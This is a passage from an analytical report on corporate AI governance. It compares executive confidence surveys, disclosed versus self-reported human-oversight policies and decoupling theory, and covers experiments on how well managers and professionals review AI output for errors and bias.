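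The lack of correlation between managers' ratings of their firms and how well those firms are run is a bigger problem than the high ratings. If every manager added two points out of pride, a researcher could subtract them and still tell well-run firms from badly run ones. Without a correlation, a firm rated 9 is no more likely to be well managed than one rated 6.

The managers evidently knew useful things about their firms, since the interviewers based their scores on what the managers told them. The managers went wrong when they turned that knowledge into a single overall rating. Leaders also give an overall rating when they say in a survey how confident they are in their company's responsible use of AI. Leaders might give better information if an interviewer asked when someone last overruled an AI system and what happened next.

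The parallel is imperfect because management is an old discipline with well-known good practices, and a factory manager sees its results every day. Leaders have had less time to learn what good AI governance looks like, so there is little reason to expect their ratings to be more accurate.

### Whether leaders became more confident by 2026

The largest apparent change is in Gartner's *C-Level Strategies and Challenges in Operationalizing AI* (2026), which reports that concern about AI governance and oversight among executives in its communities fell from 71% in 2024 to 15% in 2026. Gartner takes this as a sign that executives are increasingly confident they can manage such risks.

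The earlier results make this explanation doubtful. Evanta, the Gartner company that organises these communities, ran a similar survey in 2023. The 2023 figures come from Evanta's *C-Suite Community Pulse on AI & Your Business* (2023) and Ryan's *3 Key Takeaways from C-Level Executives on Generative AI* (2023), and the 2024 figures come from Gartner's *C-Suite Community Pulse on AI Adoption* (2024).

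| | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,130 | 1,300 | 750 |
| Security | 23% | 79% | 22% |
| Data privacy | 23% | 73% | 19% |
| Governance | 20% | 71% | 15% |
| Sum of the three | 66% | 223% | 56% |
| Governance as a share of the sum | 30% | 32% | 27% |

The 2024 figures add up to 223%, so respondents must have been able to choose several concerns. The 2023 and 2026 figures add up to less than 100%, as they would if each person could name only one. Gartner does not describe the question format, but a change from one answer to several and back would explain why all three concerns rose and fell together. Governance changed little relative to the other two.

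Other changes would also have affected the 15%. In 2026, Gartner added difficulty showing a return on investment to the list, and 16% chose it. If respondents could give only one answer, some of that 16% might otherwise have picked governance. The 2023 item also differed, since Ryan describes it as concern about managing a workforce that uses AI tools.

Gartner suggested in 2024 that concern had risen because companies were using AI more widely, and in 2026 that it had fallen because they had learned to manage the risks. Either explanation could be partly true, but the format alone could have produced both the rise and the fall. Gartner's *Community Pulse on Strategies and Challenges in Operationalizing AI* (2026) reports that governance was still the most common obstacle to putting AI into practice in the same 2026 survey, named by 17%. Gartner also describes confidence in governing AI as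 rising, citing the 56% of all executives who were very or somewhat confident, but its summaries for 2023 and 2024 contain no confidence figure for comparison.

KPMG has better evidence of a rise. In its survey for the third quarter of 2026, 73% of leaders at American organisations were confident in their ability to manage AI risks at scale, up from 57% one quarter earlier. The second-quarter sample was 204 leaders at organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, according to KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026). If both samples were random and of that size, the margin of error on the difference would be about 9 points, so chance alone would be unlikely to explain a 16-point rise.

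Even so, large companies rarely transform their risk management in three months. KPMG's results often jump between quarters. The share of organisations reporting employee resistance to agents rose from 5% to 20% in the second quarter, and the share developing or deploying multi-agent systems rose from 6% to 25% in the third. Such jumps may come from differences in who responded each quarter. KPMG's second-quarter release and slides do not include the confidence question, so readers can't check whether its wording stayed the same.

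The new confidence is also more common than one basic safeguard. In the third quarter, 49% of organisations had defined high-risk situations in which AI may not decide alone, so at least 24% of leaders (73 − 49) were confident even though their organisations had not done this. In the previous quarter, 43% had named human oversight skills as a challenge in deploying agents, according to KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026).

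Executives in IBM's survey were much less confident. 11% felt completely prepared for more agents, 77% said that AI adoption was outpacing their governance, and 70% said that teams were deploying technology faster than the IT department could track it. IBM and the research firm Oxford Economics surveyed them in 33 countries and territories between January and April 2026, before the two KPMG surveys that found 57% and 73%.

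IBM's 11% is compatible with KPMG's 73% because the two surveys measured different things. IBM asked technology chiefs about the number of agents they expected a year later and counted only the strongest answer. KPMG asked business leaders about their existing capabilities and did not publish its cut-off. A leader could be fairly confident about the agents a company has now and still not feel completely prepared for the 38% increase that IBM's respondents expected by 2027. IBM gives no earlier figure, so its 11% is not evidence that confidence is falling.

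Average confidence could also rise because more companies reach a later stage of using AI. In Grant Thornton's survey, 7% of leaders whose organisations were piloting AI were very confident of passing the audit, compared with 74% where AI was fully integrated. If the share of companies with fully integrated AI grew from 20% to 40% and the rest were all piloting it, overall confidence would rise from about 20% to 34%, even if confidence at each stage stayed the same.

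Views may well have become more favourable since 2023, as KPMG's figures suggest. The fall in Gartner's figures probably reflects the question asked rather than a change in executives' views. None of these surveys repeated Workday's original question, so they cannot show whether more than 29% would now be very confident about business in general.

### Whether low confidence is a good sign

Low confidence may show that leaders understand the risks. In EY's first wave, chief executives were the least likely to claim strong controls. Only 18% said their organisation had them for fairness and bias, compared with an average of 33% for all top executives. Their average level of concern about responsible AI was also higher, at 38% against 23% to 28% in other roles. Leaders who doubt their controls are more likely to pay for better ones than leaders who think their controls are already strong.

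This view has some general support. Justin Kruger and David Dunning found in 1999 that students who did worst on tests of logic, grammar and humour overestimated themselves most. On average, those in the bottom quarter did better than about 12% of the students but believed they had done better than about 62%. This pattern may be partly a statistical effect, since people with the lowest scores have little room to underestimate themselves.

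Chief executives were the most cautious group in EY's first wave, but they were among the lowest scorers on its test in the second. Their doubts may reflect a general sense that something could go wrong, or their greater exposure if it does, rather than detailed knowledge of controls.

The opposite view is that leaders report low confidence because their governance is weak, and Grant Thornton's results fit it. None of the 28 respondents at the earliest stage of exploring AI were very confident of passing an audit, and confidence was highest where AI was fully integrated. In KPMG's global survey, according to Cybersecurity Dive, 20% of companies still experimenting with AI were confident of managing its risks, compared with 49% of those furthest ahead. KPMG's *Global AI Pulse Q1 2026* (2026) also links progress with AI to greater confidence in employees' skills. If experience mainly taught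 leaders how much could go wrong, the most experienced companies should have been less confident.

Grant Thornton's survey measured how confident leaders were that their companies would pass an audit, and nobody audited the companies. It therefore doesn't support Grant Thornton's conclusion that companies with fully integrated AI are "10 times more likely to pass". The same person rated both the company's progress and its chances in an audit, so an optimist may call a half-finished project "fully integrated" and then be very confident about the audit too. Leaders who have put AI into every department also have more reason to believe that it is under control.

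Both explanations can be true of different companies, and the average level of confidence can't show which applies to which company. Finding out would require an independent assessment of each company whose leader answered. For example, auditors could assess 1,000 companies, of which 220 had very confident leaders, as in Grant Thornton's survey.

| Invented result | Very confident leaders (220) | Other leaders (780) |
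|---|---|---|
| Low confidence reflects awareness | 110 pass (50%) | 468 pass (60%) |
| Low confidence reflects weak governance | 176 pass (80%) | 156 pass (20%) |

In the first case, the doubters run companies that are governed at least as well as the others, and the confident leaders are often wrong. In the second, most leaders in both groups judge their own companies correctly, so a low score in a survey would be a useful warning. If the pass rate were the same in both groups, confidence would not indicate how well a company is governed, much as the ratings in the World Management Survey did not indicate how well a company was managed.

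IBM's respondents reported an average of 54 agent incidents in the previous year, each an unintended or harmful event that a person had to correct. About nine of these took more than four hours to contain. Counting incidents would be a poorer test than an audit, because a company that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents than one that barely monitors them, and could have a worse record despite being better governed.

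Researchers would also need to follow the companies over time. If doubt reflects awareness, companies with doubtful leaders should improve their controls faster than companies with more confident leaders that started with equally good controls. It would also help to ask leaders for a percentage instead of a phrase like "very confident", because researchers could compare the percentage with actual results. If 100 leaders each give their company an 80% chance of passing an audit, about 80 of the companies should pass.

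## Policies companies report and policies they can show

The *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) found that 98% of 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than $1 billion said their company had a formal AI governance policy. EY (2026) published the survey on 15 September 2026.

*Responsible AI in practice* (March 2026), a study of company disclosures by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, reports a much lower figure. The foundation is the charitable arm of the news and information company Thomson Reuters, and UNESCO is the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. Of the 2,972 companies they examined, 12.4% reported a policy to ensure that a human oversees AI systems. The other 87.6% either said they had no such policy or did not say whether they had one.

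### How the study of disclosures worked

The researchers set each sector's share of the sample according to the risks AI poses to its workers and to human rights. Within each sector they favoured companies with a high market value and many employees, and they aimed for about 60% from developed markets and 40% from emerging ones. Investors could also nominate companies. The final list had 1,279 companies in Asia, 802 in Europe including the UK, 600 in North America and 291 elsewhere.

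A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, then read each company's public documents, including annual reports, web pages on responsible AI, and privacy and cybersecurity policies. The model filled in a questionnaire about the company, but only where a document stated the answer explicitly. Passages that required interpretation went into a separate notes field and did not count as answers.

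For example, the researchers would probably put a bank's statement that its people "remain accountable" for decisions made with AI into the notes, even though many readers would take it to mean that someone oversees the system. They would count a statement that a credit officer must be able to override any AI decision on a loan. If a document didn't address the topic or was ambiguous, they recorded "insufficient information" rather than assuming that the company had no policy.

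Analysts checked the model's output while developing the method and later spot-checked at least 10% of the sample, or about 297 companies. Only about 37 of those would have had a human-oversight policy on record. The methodology gives no error rate, but moderate errors would not change the result much because missed policies and false positives would partly cancel out. If the model missed 10% of disclosed policies and wrongly recorded one for 2% of the companies that had disclosed none, the correct figure would be 11.8%.

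Companies could also review their entries, correct them and add information. The results therefore combine public documents with some answers from the companies themselves.

### What companies disclose

| What companies report | Share of 2,972 |
|---|---|
| An AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% |
| Oversight of AI by the board or a committee | 40% |
| A team or other resource for AI governance | 31% |
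| Being able to trace an AI system's ethical impacts to a responsible person or organisation | 15.4% |
| A policy to ensure that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
| An AI ethics committee | 3.8% |
| A formal AI model registry | 2.7% |

A model registry lists the AI models a company runs, usually with each model's purpose and the person responsible for it. A company without a registry will struggle to ensure that a human oversees every system, because it may not know which systems it has.

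Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO conclude that companies may not be turning their strategies into working controls. That is plausible, but the table would look similar if companies had the controls and did not disclose them. Annual reports routinely describe what board committees do, but few outsiders would expect them to list software models. The researchers note that board structures are easier to communicate than the processes underneath. The drop from 40% to 2.7% therefore partly reflects what companies usually publish.

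The report also gives two figures, 13% and 28.7%, for the share of companies that follow at least one AI governance framework, such as the EU's AI Act or an international standard. The lower figure is almost certainly correct, since the text beside the higher one says that nearly nine in ten companies do not publicly commit to a framework.

Another result suggests that the 28.7% figure is wrong. About 27% of the companies with an AI strategy also follow a framework, which is about 12% of all companies (0.27 × 43.7%). For 28.7% to be right, another 17% of all companies would have to follow a framework without having an AI strategy. The report also gives 28.7% as the answer to a different question, so someone may have copied the number to the wrong place.

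### Why 98% and 12% can both be right

The EY survey and the disclosure study covered different companies. EY's respondents all worked at American public companies, and 91% of those companies were already piloting or deploying AI agents. Only about a fifth of the companies in the disclosure study were North American, and some may use little AI.

Company size probably explains less than one might expect. In the disclosure study, 50.8% of companies worth at least $50 billion reported having a dedicated AI oversight body, compared with 30% of those worth less than $2 billion. Even if human-oversight policies were twice as common among large companies as in the whole sample, the share among large companies would be only about 25%.

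The policies also differ. A formal AI governance policy could be a short rule against pasting customer data into a chatbot, with no mention of human oversight. In the disclosure study, the closest match to EY's question is probably the 43.7% with an AI strategy or guidelines, though a strategy may be mainly about growth.

EY also asked people about documents that outsiders cannot see, while the disclosure study mostly counted public ones. Companies keep many internal policies confidential, and their lawyers may advise against publishing a promise that a customer could later quote in court.

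These differences can combine, as an invented example shows. If 98% of companies had an AI governance policy, half of those policies required human oversight, and a quarter of the companies with that requirement published it, about 12% of companies (0.98 × 0.5 × 0.25) would have a published human-oversight policy.

### What silence leaves open

The disclosure study gives a minimum for the share of companies with a human-oversight policy, but hardly any maximum. Let d be the share that disclose a policy and n the share that say they have none. If all these statements are true, the real share lies between

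d and 1 − n.

In the report, 12.4% of companies disclosed a policy. The report does not separate companies that said they had no policy from those that said nothing. If all the others said nothing, the real share with a policy could be anywhere from 12.4% to 100%.

Narrowing this range requires an assumption about how many companies with a policy publish it. If half do, about 25% of all companies have a policy, and if a quarter do, about 50% have one. The share could reach 98% only if about one in eight companies with a policy published it.

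Such widespread secrecy is possible but would be a little surprising, because a human-oversight policy makes a company look good. Ten investors who together manage $1.2 trillion also support the project behind the study and encourage companies to take part.

Companies that reported an AI impact assessment, which examines the harm a system could do, were more likely to report a human-oversight policy. In the study, 836 companies reported at least one assessment, and 28.7% of them also reported an oversight policy. That is about 240 of the roughly 369 companies that reported such a policy. The remaining 129 or so make up 6% of the 2,136 companies that reported no impact assessment.

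Companies that reported an impact assessment were nearly five times as likely to report a human-oversight policy. Some of this difference must arise because some companies write more about AI than others. But even among companies that reported an impact assessment, more than 70% did not report a human-oversight policy. Unless companies are unusually secretive about oversight, many probably have no such policy, or have one too vague for the model to count.

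Neither figure comes from observing what companies do. EY's 98% is based on what respondents reported, and nobody appears to have asked them for the policy itself. A published policy is easier to verify, but it proves only that the company wrote it. To compare the two methods fairly, researchers would have to ask the same companies whether they have a human-oversight policy, read any such policy in confidence, and then look for it in the companies' public documents.

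### What happens to a policy under pressure

Neely, who advises companies on technology and AI governance, also summarises EY's other results. They suggest that a formal policy often fails to control what a company does with AI:

- 47% said that their company had at some point bypassed governance to meet a deployment deadline.
- 26% said that they could not detect unauthorised AI agents in their own systems.
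- Roughly half of those piloting or deploying agents had not updated their governance to cover the risks of agents.
- 36% had already had an AI incident with material negative effects.

The survey had 202 respondents, so the margin of error on the 47% figure for bypassing governance would be about 7 points if the sample were random. If that figure and the 98% figure for having a policy both cover all respondents, at least 45% (98 + 47 − 100) worked at companies that had a policy and had bypassed their own governance.

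The 47% is a share of companies, not deployments, so it includes companies that skipped one review in 200 as well as those that skip them all. Companies with many AI projects also have more chances to skip a review, so the figure could rise as companies use more AI, even if they skip the same proportion of reviews.

It also matters who bypassed the processes. The headline of Gonzalez (2026), *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*, attributes the bypassing to staff, but the article describes the 47% as decision-makers who know that their organisation bypassed its processes. An employee who secretly avoids a review breaks the policy, but an executive who waives the review to launch on time may be using a power that the policy grants. In that case, stricter enforcement among staff would achieve little.

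An earlier EY poll of technology executives comes closer to measuring how often this happens. EY's *autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026) reports that 52% of department-level AI initiatives were running without formal approval or oversight. In the same poll, 85% of technology leaders prioritized speed to market over exhaustive vetting. The two results are consistent with each other, but technology companies may be more hurried than most, and executives may not have an accurate count of unapproved projects.

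The 26% who cannot detect unauthorised agents have a more basic problem. Suppose a sales employee connects an AI agent to a work email account to answer customers. A policy may require a manager to approve the agent's messages, but the manager cannot do so without knowing the agent exists. The remaining 74% may not have good detection either, since they may believe they can find such agents but have never tested this.

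EY's most encouraging result concerns formal assurance reviews, in which a reviewer checks an AI system against the company's requirements. Neely reports that 92% of these "surfaced problems" and that the reviews then changed decisions about deployment. His wording doesn't make clear whether he means 92% of reviews or 92% of the organisations that held them. The second would be much less impressive, because an organisation would count even if only one of its 50 reviews found a problem.

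Companies may also send their riskiest systems for review, so problems could be less common in systems that nobody reviewed. EY sells assurance, and John McLain, who co-wrote EY's article on the survey, *AI governance has entered its next phase* (Jackson and McLain, 2026), is a deputy leader for AI in that part of the firm. Still, if the reviews did change decisions, governance at these companies has a practical effect when somebody carries it out.

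In a newer and larger survey, EY and Oxford Economics asked 1,754 senior business and government leaders about controls on AI agents, according to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026). Only 6% said their organisation could monitor most or all of its agents, detect problems and recover from them, while 41% let agents make or approve material business decisions.

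At least 35% of organisations (41 − 6) therefore gave agents this authority without having all three capabilities across most of their agents. The 6% excludes organisations that lack even one capability, such as those that monitor every agent but have no recovery plan. The 41% may include decisions that a person reviews before they take effect, which would help explain why it is so much higher than the 5% in Grant Thornton's survey who let agents carry out high-stakes decisions with no human review.

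### What "mature" governance means

Consultancies often ask how mature a company's governance is, which should reveal more than asking whether it has a policy. The results are much lower than 98%, but they depend on how the sponsor defines "mature".

For its *State of AI* (2026), the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte surveyed 3,235 leaders, from directors to board members, in 24 countries in August and September 2025. All their organisations had at least one AI system in daily use. Of the leaders, 21% reported having a mature model for governing autonomous agents.

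Deloitte doesn't define "mature" for that figure, so respondents seem to have used their own definitions. The report says companies need clear limits on which decisions agents may make alone, real-time monitoring, and records of everything an agent did, but a respondent could have called a model mature without having any of these.

The base for the 21% also includes the quarter of companies that did not use agents and so had none to govern. If none of these companies claimed a mature model, the share among companies that use agents would be 28% (21/75).

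In *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), McKinsey relies less on respondents' own idea of maturity. It surveyed people responsible for AI governance, risk or investment at about 500 organisations and assessed their answers against its own four-level model, which runs from developing basic practices to a comprehensive and proactive programme. About 30% of organisations reached level three or higher in governance. McKinsey also gives this figure as "about one-third", probably because of rounding.

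McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey*, which covers an earlier round of the survey, reports an average score of 2.0 on a scale from 0 to 4. McKinsey took this to mean that organisations were still integrating practices such as risk indicators, data quality guidelines and incident response plans. An organisation at level three should therefore have most of these in place but still lack a comprehensive programme.

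| | Deloitte | McKinsey |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Governance of autonomous agents | Governance of AI in general |
| Who decides what is mature | The respondent | McKinsey, from the respondent's answers |
| Meaning of "mature" | No stated definition | Level three or higher out of four |
| Share | 21% | About 30% |

McKinsey reports a similar share for the control of agents, so the subject may explain little of the difference between the two firms' results. Both firms rely on respondents' accounts of their own organisations, and both sell advice on becoming more mature.

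Deloitte also offers a reason why companies might adopt policies before they can put them into practice. The share of companies that felt highly prepared for AI rose 6 points to 30% for risk and governance and 3 points to 42% for strategy, but fell for technical infrastructure, data management and talent. Deloitte suggests that strategy and governance advanced faster because they depend mainly on executives making decisions and writing policies. Executives can approve a rule on human oversight in an afternoon, but hiring and training people to carry it out may take a year.

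Deloitte's interviews include the case of an AI leader who discovered that their company had no clear inventory of the AI tools and models it was running, because teams had developed them without a central record. A leader at such a company could still truthfully report a formal policy in EY's survey.

### Decoupling or delay

Sociologists call the separation of a company's formal policy from its daily practice **decoupling**. John Meyer and Brian Rowan described it in a 1977 article on why organisations in the same field have such similar formal structures. They argued that organisations often adopt a structure because regulators, investors and the public regard it as proper, whether or not it improves the work. The structure gives the organisation legitimacy, which brings it money and support.

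The structure may then interfere with the work, as when an AI review board reassures investors but delays product launches. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations handle this conflict by keeping the structure and letting employees work around it. In their account, organisations leave goals vague, avoid close inspection and assume everyone is acting in good faith. Nobody has to plan the deception, and senior leaders may sincerely believe the policy works.

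James Westphal and Edward Zajac showed in 2001 that several large American companies had announced share buyback programmes and then did not carry them out. This decoupling was more common where chief executives had more power over their boards. Investors could eventually check how many shares a company had bought, but they have no comparable way to check how often an employee overruled an AI system.

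Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell extended the idea in 2012 by distinguishing two kinds of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, a company doesn't follow its own policy. For example, it requires human approval of AI decisions but never asks anyone for it. In means–ends decoupling, the company follows the policy but the policy doesn't serve its purpose, as when employees approve every decision but their approvals prevent no harm. Bromley and Powell expected means–ends decoupling to spread as outsiders demanded more proof of compliance. Counting policies cannot detect either kind, and even proof that employees follow a policy would not rule out means–ends decoupling.

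A gap between policy and practice can also be temporary. A company usually has to decide who may approve an AI decision before it can train reviewers or build an approval screen, so the policy comes first. Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen argued in 2013 that companies' talk about social responsibility can be useful even when they don't yet do what they say, because employees and critics can hold them to it.

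In a 2010 study of a government agency in a post-communist country, András Tilcsik described one way a policy that exists mainly on paper can come into use. The agency had adopted a new budgeting method largely for show. To make the method look credible, it hired people with the right training, and they eventually put it into practice.

A company that has not yet updated its policy for AI agents may just be late, since agents became common only recently. The higher scores in Deloitte's and McKinsey's latest surveys also suggest that practice may be catching up. McKinsey's average rose from 2.0 to 2.3, but the firm had also added a dimension for agents to its model and surveyed fewer people.

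Bypassing governance to meet a deadline looks more like decoupling. The company had a process and set it aside when it became inconvenient, as Meyer and Rowan would have predicted. But a single exception under pressure is weak evidence of decoupling, and nobody would need to bypass governance that was purely ceremonial. The companies most likely to report a bypass may be those whose reviews are strict enough to delay a launch.

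Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by comparing companies that adopted their policies at different times. If the problem is delay, a company that has required human approval for three years should have more trained reviewers and fewer bypassed reviews than a similar company that adopted the rule last month. If the problem is decoupling, the age of the policy should make little difference. Researchers would need each policy's adoption date and the review records.

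## Whether human review takes place and catches errors

A company can follow its own policy on human approval and still let errors through. A reviewer has to examine the case, notice the error and then correct it, so the share of errors that review stops is

e × n × c,

where e is the share of cases the reviewer examines, n is the share of errors they notice in those cases, and c is the share of noticed errors they correct. If reviewers examine 90% of cases, notice half of the errors and correct 80% of those, they stop 36% of all errors. A rule that made them open every case would raise this to only 40%.

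### What a reviewer needs

Reviewers need time, information, competence and authority to catch and correct errors. Without enough time, they skip or skim cases, and a company that bypasses its governance to meet a deadline may leave them no time at all. They need to know how the AI reached its result and understand the work well enough to notice when the result is wrong. They must also be free to overrule the AI without getting into trouble.

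Reviewers who have all of this may still decide that checking is not worth the effort. *Delegation and Verification under AI* models this as a rational choice and shows that a tiny difference in a worker's ability to verify AI output can lead to very different behaviour. Suppose that 2% of outputs contain an error, that each missed error costs the reviewer $100 in lost bonus, and that checking one output takes effort worth $1 to the reviewer. Checking then pays only if

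0.02 × n × $100 > $1,

which means that n must be above 50%. A reviewer who notices 55% of errors will check every output, and one who notices 45% will check none. If a missed error costs the company $10,000, it would want both of them to check, since even the weaker reviewer would save it an average of $90 per output.

In a 2026 survey of 505 executives by HFS Research and the technology services company Altimetrik, 53% named human-in-the-loop processes among the top three ways their organisation builds trust in AI. This was the most common answer, and HFS Research calls it the "primary" mechanism, but those executives did not necessarily rank it first.

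The survey also asked how well leaders and teams understand the way AI makes decisions in their organisation:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| They can clearly see how the AI reaches its decisions | 18% |
| They get explanations, but mostly need experts to make sense of them | 26% |
| They know what the AI recommends but not why | 32% |
| They can see how it decides only some of the time | 18% |
| They often depend on decisions that they only partly understand | 7% |

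HFS Research concludes that only 18% of organisations can question the reasoning behind what they approve. That is a strict reading, because a loan officer who can ask a data scientist to explain a recommendation may be able to question it well enough. Counting the 26% that rely on experts, 44% get a usable explanation of some kind. But 53% rely on human review to build trust, so at least 35% (53 − 18) do so without giving people a clear view of how the AI decides.

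Final authority over decisions was also uncertain. When AI and human judgment differ, 26% of respondents said human judgment ultimately prevails, 30% said they hold a joint review, and 29% said it depends on the function or process. The remaining 15% said the AI's recommendation often carries more weight or decides the matter. HFS Research infers that three in four organisations have no documented rule for such conflicts, but the survey question did not cover documentation, and organisations that hold a joint review may well do so under a written rule.

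Formal authority can also be hard to use. In *From Tool to Agent* (2026), workers whose schedules or resources an AI system allocated said they followed it by default and found it burdensome to depart from it. They also had fewer managers and colleagues to ask for an exception. Some reviewers may not want to use their authority, like the third of executives in Charter's survey who trust AI over their own judgment.

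### Managers and planted errors

The HFS Research figures reflect what respondents reported about their practices. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave managers documents with planted errors to observe how they reviewed them. Emma Wiles works at Boston University, and her three co-authors work at a research institute belonging to the consultancy BCG.

The team recruited 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources (HR) and finance through an expert network. All reviewed other people's documents as part of their job. They answered a survey, and 857 returned about a week later for the experiment. The researchers excluded 44 who failed an attention check, and 713 of the remaining 813 submitted reviewed documents. The draft paper dates the work to January 2025, but its public registration, Bedard's *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (2026), shows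 that the work took place in January 2026.

Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents, which were job descriptions for HR managers and budgets for finance managers. The documents were identical for everyone in the same field. The researchers randomly told each manager one of three things about who had drafted them:

- an AI tool that the manager had recently started using
- ALEX-3, an "AI employee" who had reported to the manager for six months and appeared on the organisation chart
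- Alex, a human employee with the same position and length of service.

The main measure of review quality was an F1 score, which combines two shares. Precision (P) is the share of flagged passages that really were errors, and recall (R) is the share of errors that the manager caught. The score is

F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

If a document set has 20 errors and a manager flags ten passages, eight of them correctly, precision is 80%, recall is 40% and F1 is 0.53. Flagging every passage would give perfect recall but poor precision, so the F1 score would not be high.

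Afterwards, managers could ask for a second reviewer. In one version of the question, this was free, and almost everyone did. In the other, managers who asked earned money if they had caught less than half of the errors and lost money if they had caught more. Managers also divided 100 points of responsibility for the documents between themselves, their team, the AI system and their organisation's leadership.

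Across the whole sample, the "AI employee" label had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. The results differed for managers whose companies already listed AI agents on an organisation chart or similar chart of who does what. In the first survey, 23% of managers said their company did so.

| Outcome | All managers: AI tool | All managers: change with "AI employee" | Agents on chart: AI tool | Agents on chart: change with "AI employee" |
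|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.48 | −0.004 | 0.44 | −0.069 |
| Errors caught (recall) | 41% | −0.4 points | 37% | −7.1 points |
| Requested a second reviewer at a possible cost | 46% | +2.6 points | 50% | +22.1 points |
| Responsibility assigned to oneself | 59% | −1.7 points | 51% | −9.3 points |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI | 14% | +3.2 points | 19% | +8.4 points |

F1 fell by about 16% from 0.44, and requests for a second reviewer rose by 44%. Managers at these companies did not react the same way to the human Alex, so the word "employee" alone does not explain the change. Wiles and colleagues suggest that managers feel responsible for a tool's mistakes, as they would for a spreadsheet's, but see an AI employee's mistakes as its own. An AI system cannot lose its bonus or its job, so perhaps no one who can face consequences feels responsible.

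### How far to trust the subgroup result

About 190 of the 813 managers worked at companies with agents on a chart, or roughly 60 for each label, so the estimates are imprecise. The label's effect on F1 differed by 8.4 points between these managers and the rest (95% confidence interval about 1 to 16). The evidence is stronger for requests for a second reviewer, where the difference was 25 points (about 8 to 42). It is weaker for shifts in responsibility, where the differences between the two groups of managers are not significant at the 5% level.

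The tables in the draft compare the two groups of managers on 24 outcomes. Four differences are significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about one. The four are not independent, because recall is part of F1 and both affect whether a manager was right to ask for help. The public part of the registration does not mention a comparison by organisation chart, and the full analysis plan is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the team planned the comparison in advance.

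Wiles and colleagues randomised the labels but not whether a company had agents on a chart, and companies that did were larger, more often in technology and more enthusiastic about AI. The researchers checked whether company size, industry or managers' own AI use produced the same pattern and found that none did. The descriptions also differed in more than the label. The AI tool was new to the manager, while ALEX-3 had six months of service, so managers might reasonably check the tool more carefully.

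The overall null result is consistent with the subgroup result. If the label lowered F1 by 6.9 points for 23% of managers and raised it by 1.5 points for the other 77%, as the estimates imply, the average change would be about −0.4 points, which matches the overall finding. The most plausible reading is that the label can weaken review at companies that already treat AI agents as staff, but a second experiment with more managers from such companies is needed to confirm it.

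Several accounts of the study don't mention that its finding applies only to a subgroup of managers. BCG's notice of a Harvard Business Review article by Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026), *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, says that managers identified 18% fewer errors, as if this applied to all of the more than 1,200 managers. O’Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your “coworkers”*, does the same, and Fortune (2026) reports that the practice makes human employees worse at their jobs. The team published a new version of the paper in July 2026. According to HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, the new version still reports a drop of about 16%, but only among the 23% of managers whose companies list agents on a chart, and little change for the others.

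More requests for a second reviewer are not necessarily a bad sign, because managers who caught fewer errors had more reason to ask for help. Under the "AI employee" label, managers at companies with agents on a chart were also more often right about whether they needed it. Suppose a second reviewer catches 40% of the errors that remain. With the AI tool label, the two reviewers would together catch about 50% of errors (37% + 63% × 50% × 40%). With the "AI employee" label, they would also catch about 50% (30% + 70% × 72% × 40%), but the company would pay for more reviews.

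A more robust finding is that managers missed about six in ten errors under every label. They were experienced reviewers, though they had only about four minutes per document if they tried to finish all five. Managers at companies with agents on a chart were more likely to say they review AI-generated content more thoroughly (66%, versus 59% elsewhere), but they did not score higher when reviewing the AI tool's drafts.

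Colleagues and customers may blame the reviewer more than the reviewer expects. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports that people hold an employee more responsible when the employee works with an AI. For example, a manager who blames the AI for a budget error could still be held responsible by others. The paper recommends that companies state clearly who may override the AI.

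### Professionals who oversaw a biased AI

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, tested whether human oversight stops an AI from discriminating. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the three-stage experiment.

First, 528 people in Italy and Germany acted as applicants. They spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, a task that stood in for job performance. They also received a loan that tripled in value and decided how much of it to repay.

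The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models could use gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models received neither characteristic.

Finally, 1,411 HR and banking professionals in the two countries each chose between two applicants 12 times. The researchers randomly assigned 460 to decide alone, 474 to see recommendations from a fair AI and 477 to see recommendations from a generic one. Participants' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. Those with an AI could see how each characteristic had affected its grade, and the researchers warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

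Without AI, the professionals favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. With the fair AI, the gender gap disappeared but the preference for Germans remained. With the generic AI, they favoured men. They were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, so human oversight did not prevent the discrimination, despite the warning and the freedom to choose either applicant.

The professionals often went against the AI's grades. Even when it gave one applicant a much better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The experiment did not measure how much bias they removed, because it had no group in which the AI decided alone. They probably removed a good deal, since an AI acting alone would have chosen the applicant with the better grade every time. But their decisions were still biased against women, unlike those of professionals who worked without AI.

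The reviewers also had a reason to accept the bias, because most would have earned more by always following either AI than they did by choosing for themselves. In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 participants said they would put their company's interests above their own idea of fairness. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and said that without feedback on outcomes they could not judge whether their decisions had been right.

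The study used adding up numbers as a crude substitute for a job, and real recruiters meet candidates before hiring them. Participants also questioned the choice of applicant characteristics. Still, in a summary of the study, the EU Policy Lab (2025) reasonably concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight partly to protect fundamental rights, so its failure to do so alone is a problem for the law as well as for employers.

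### New York City's law on hiring tools

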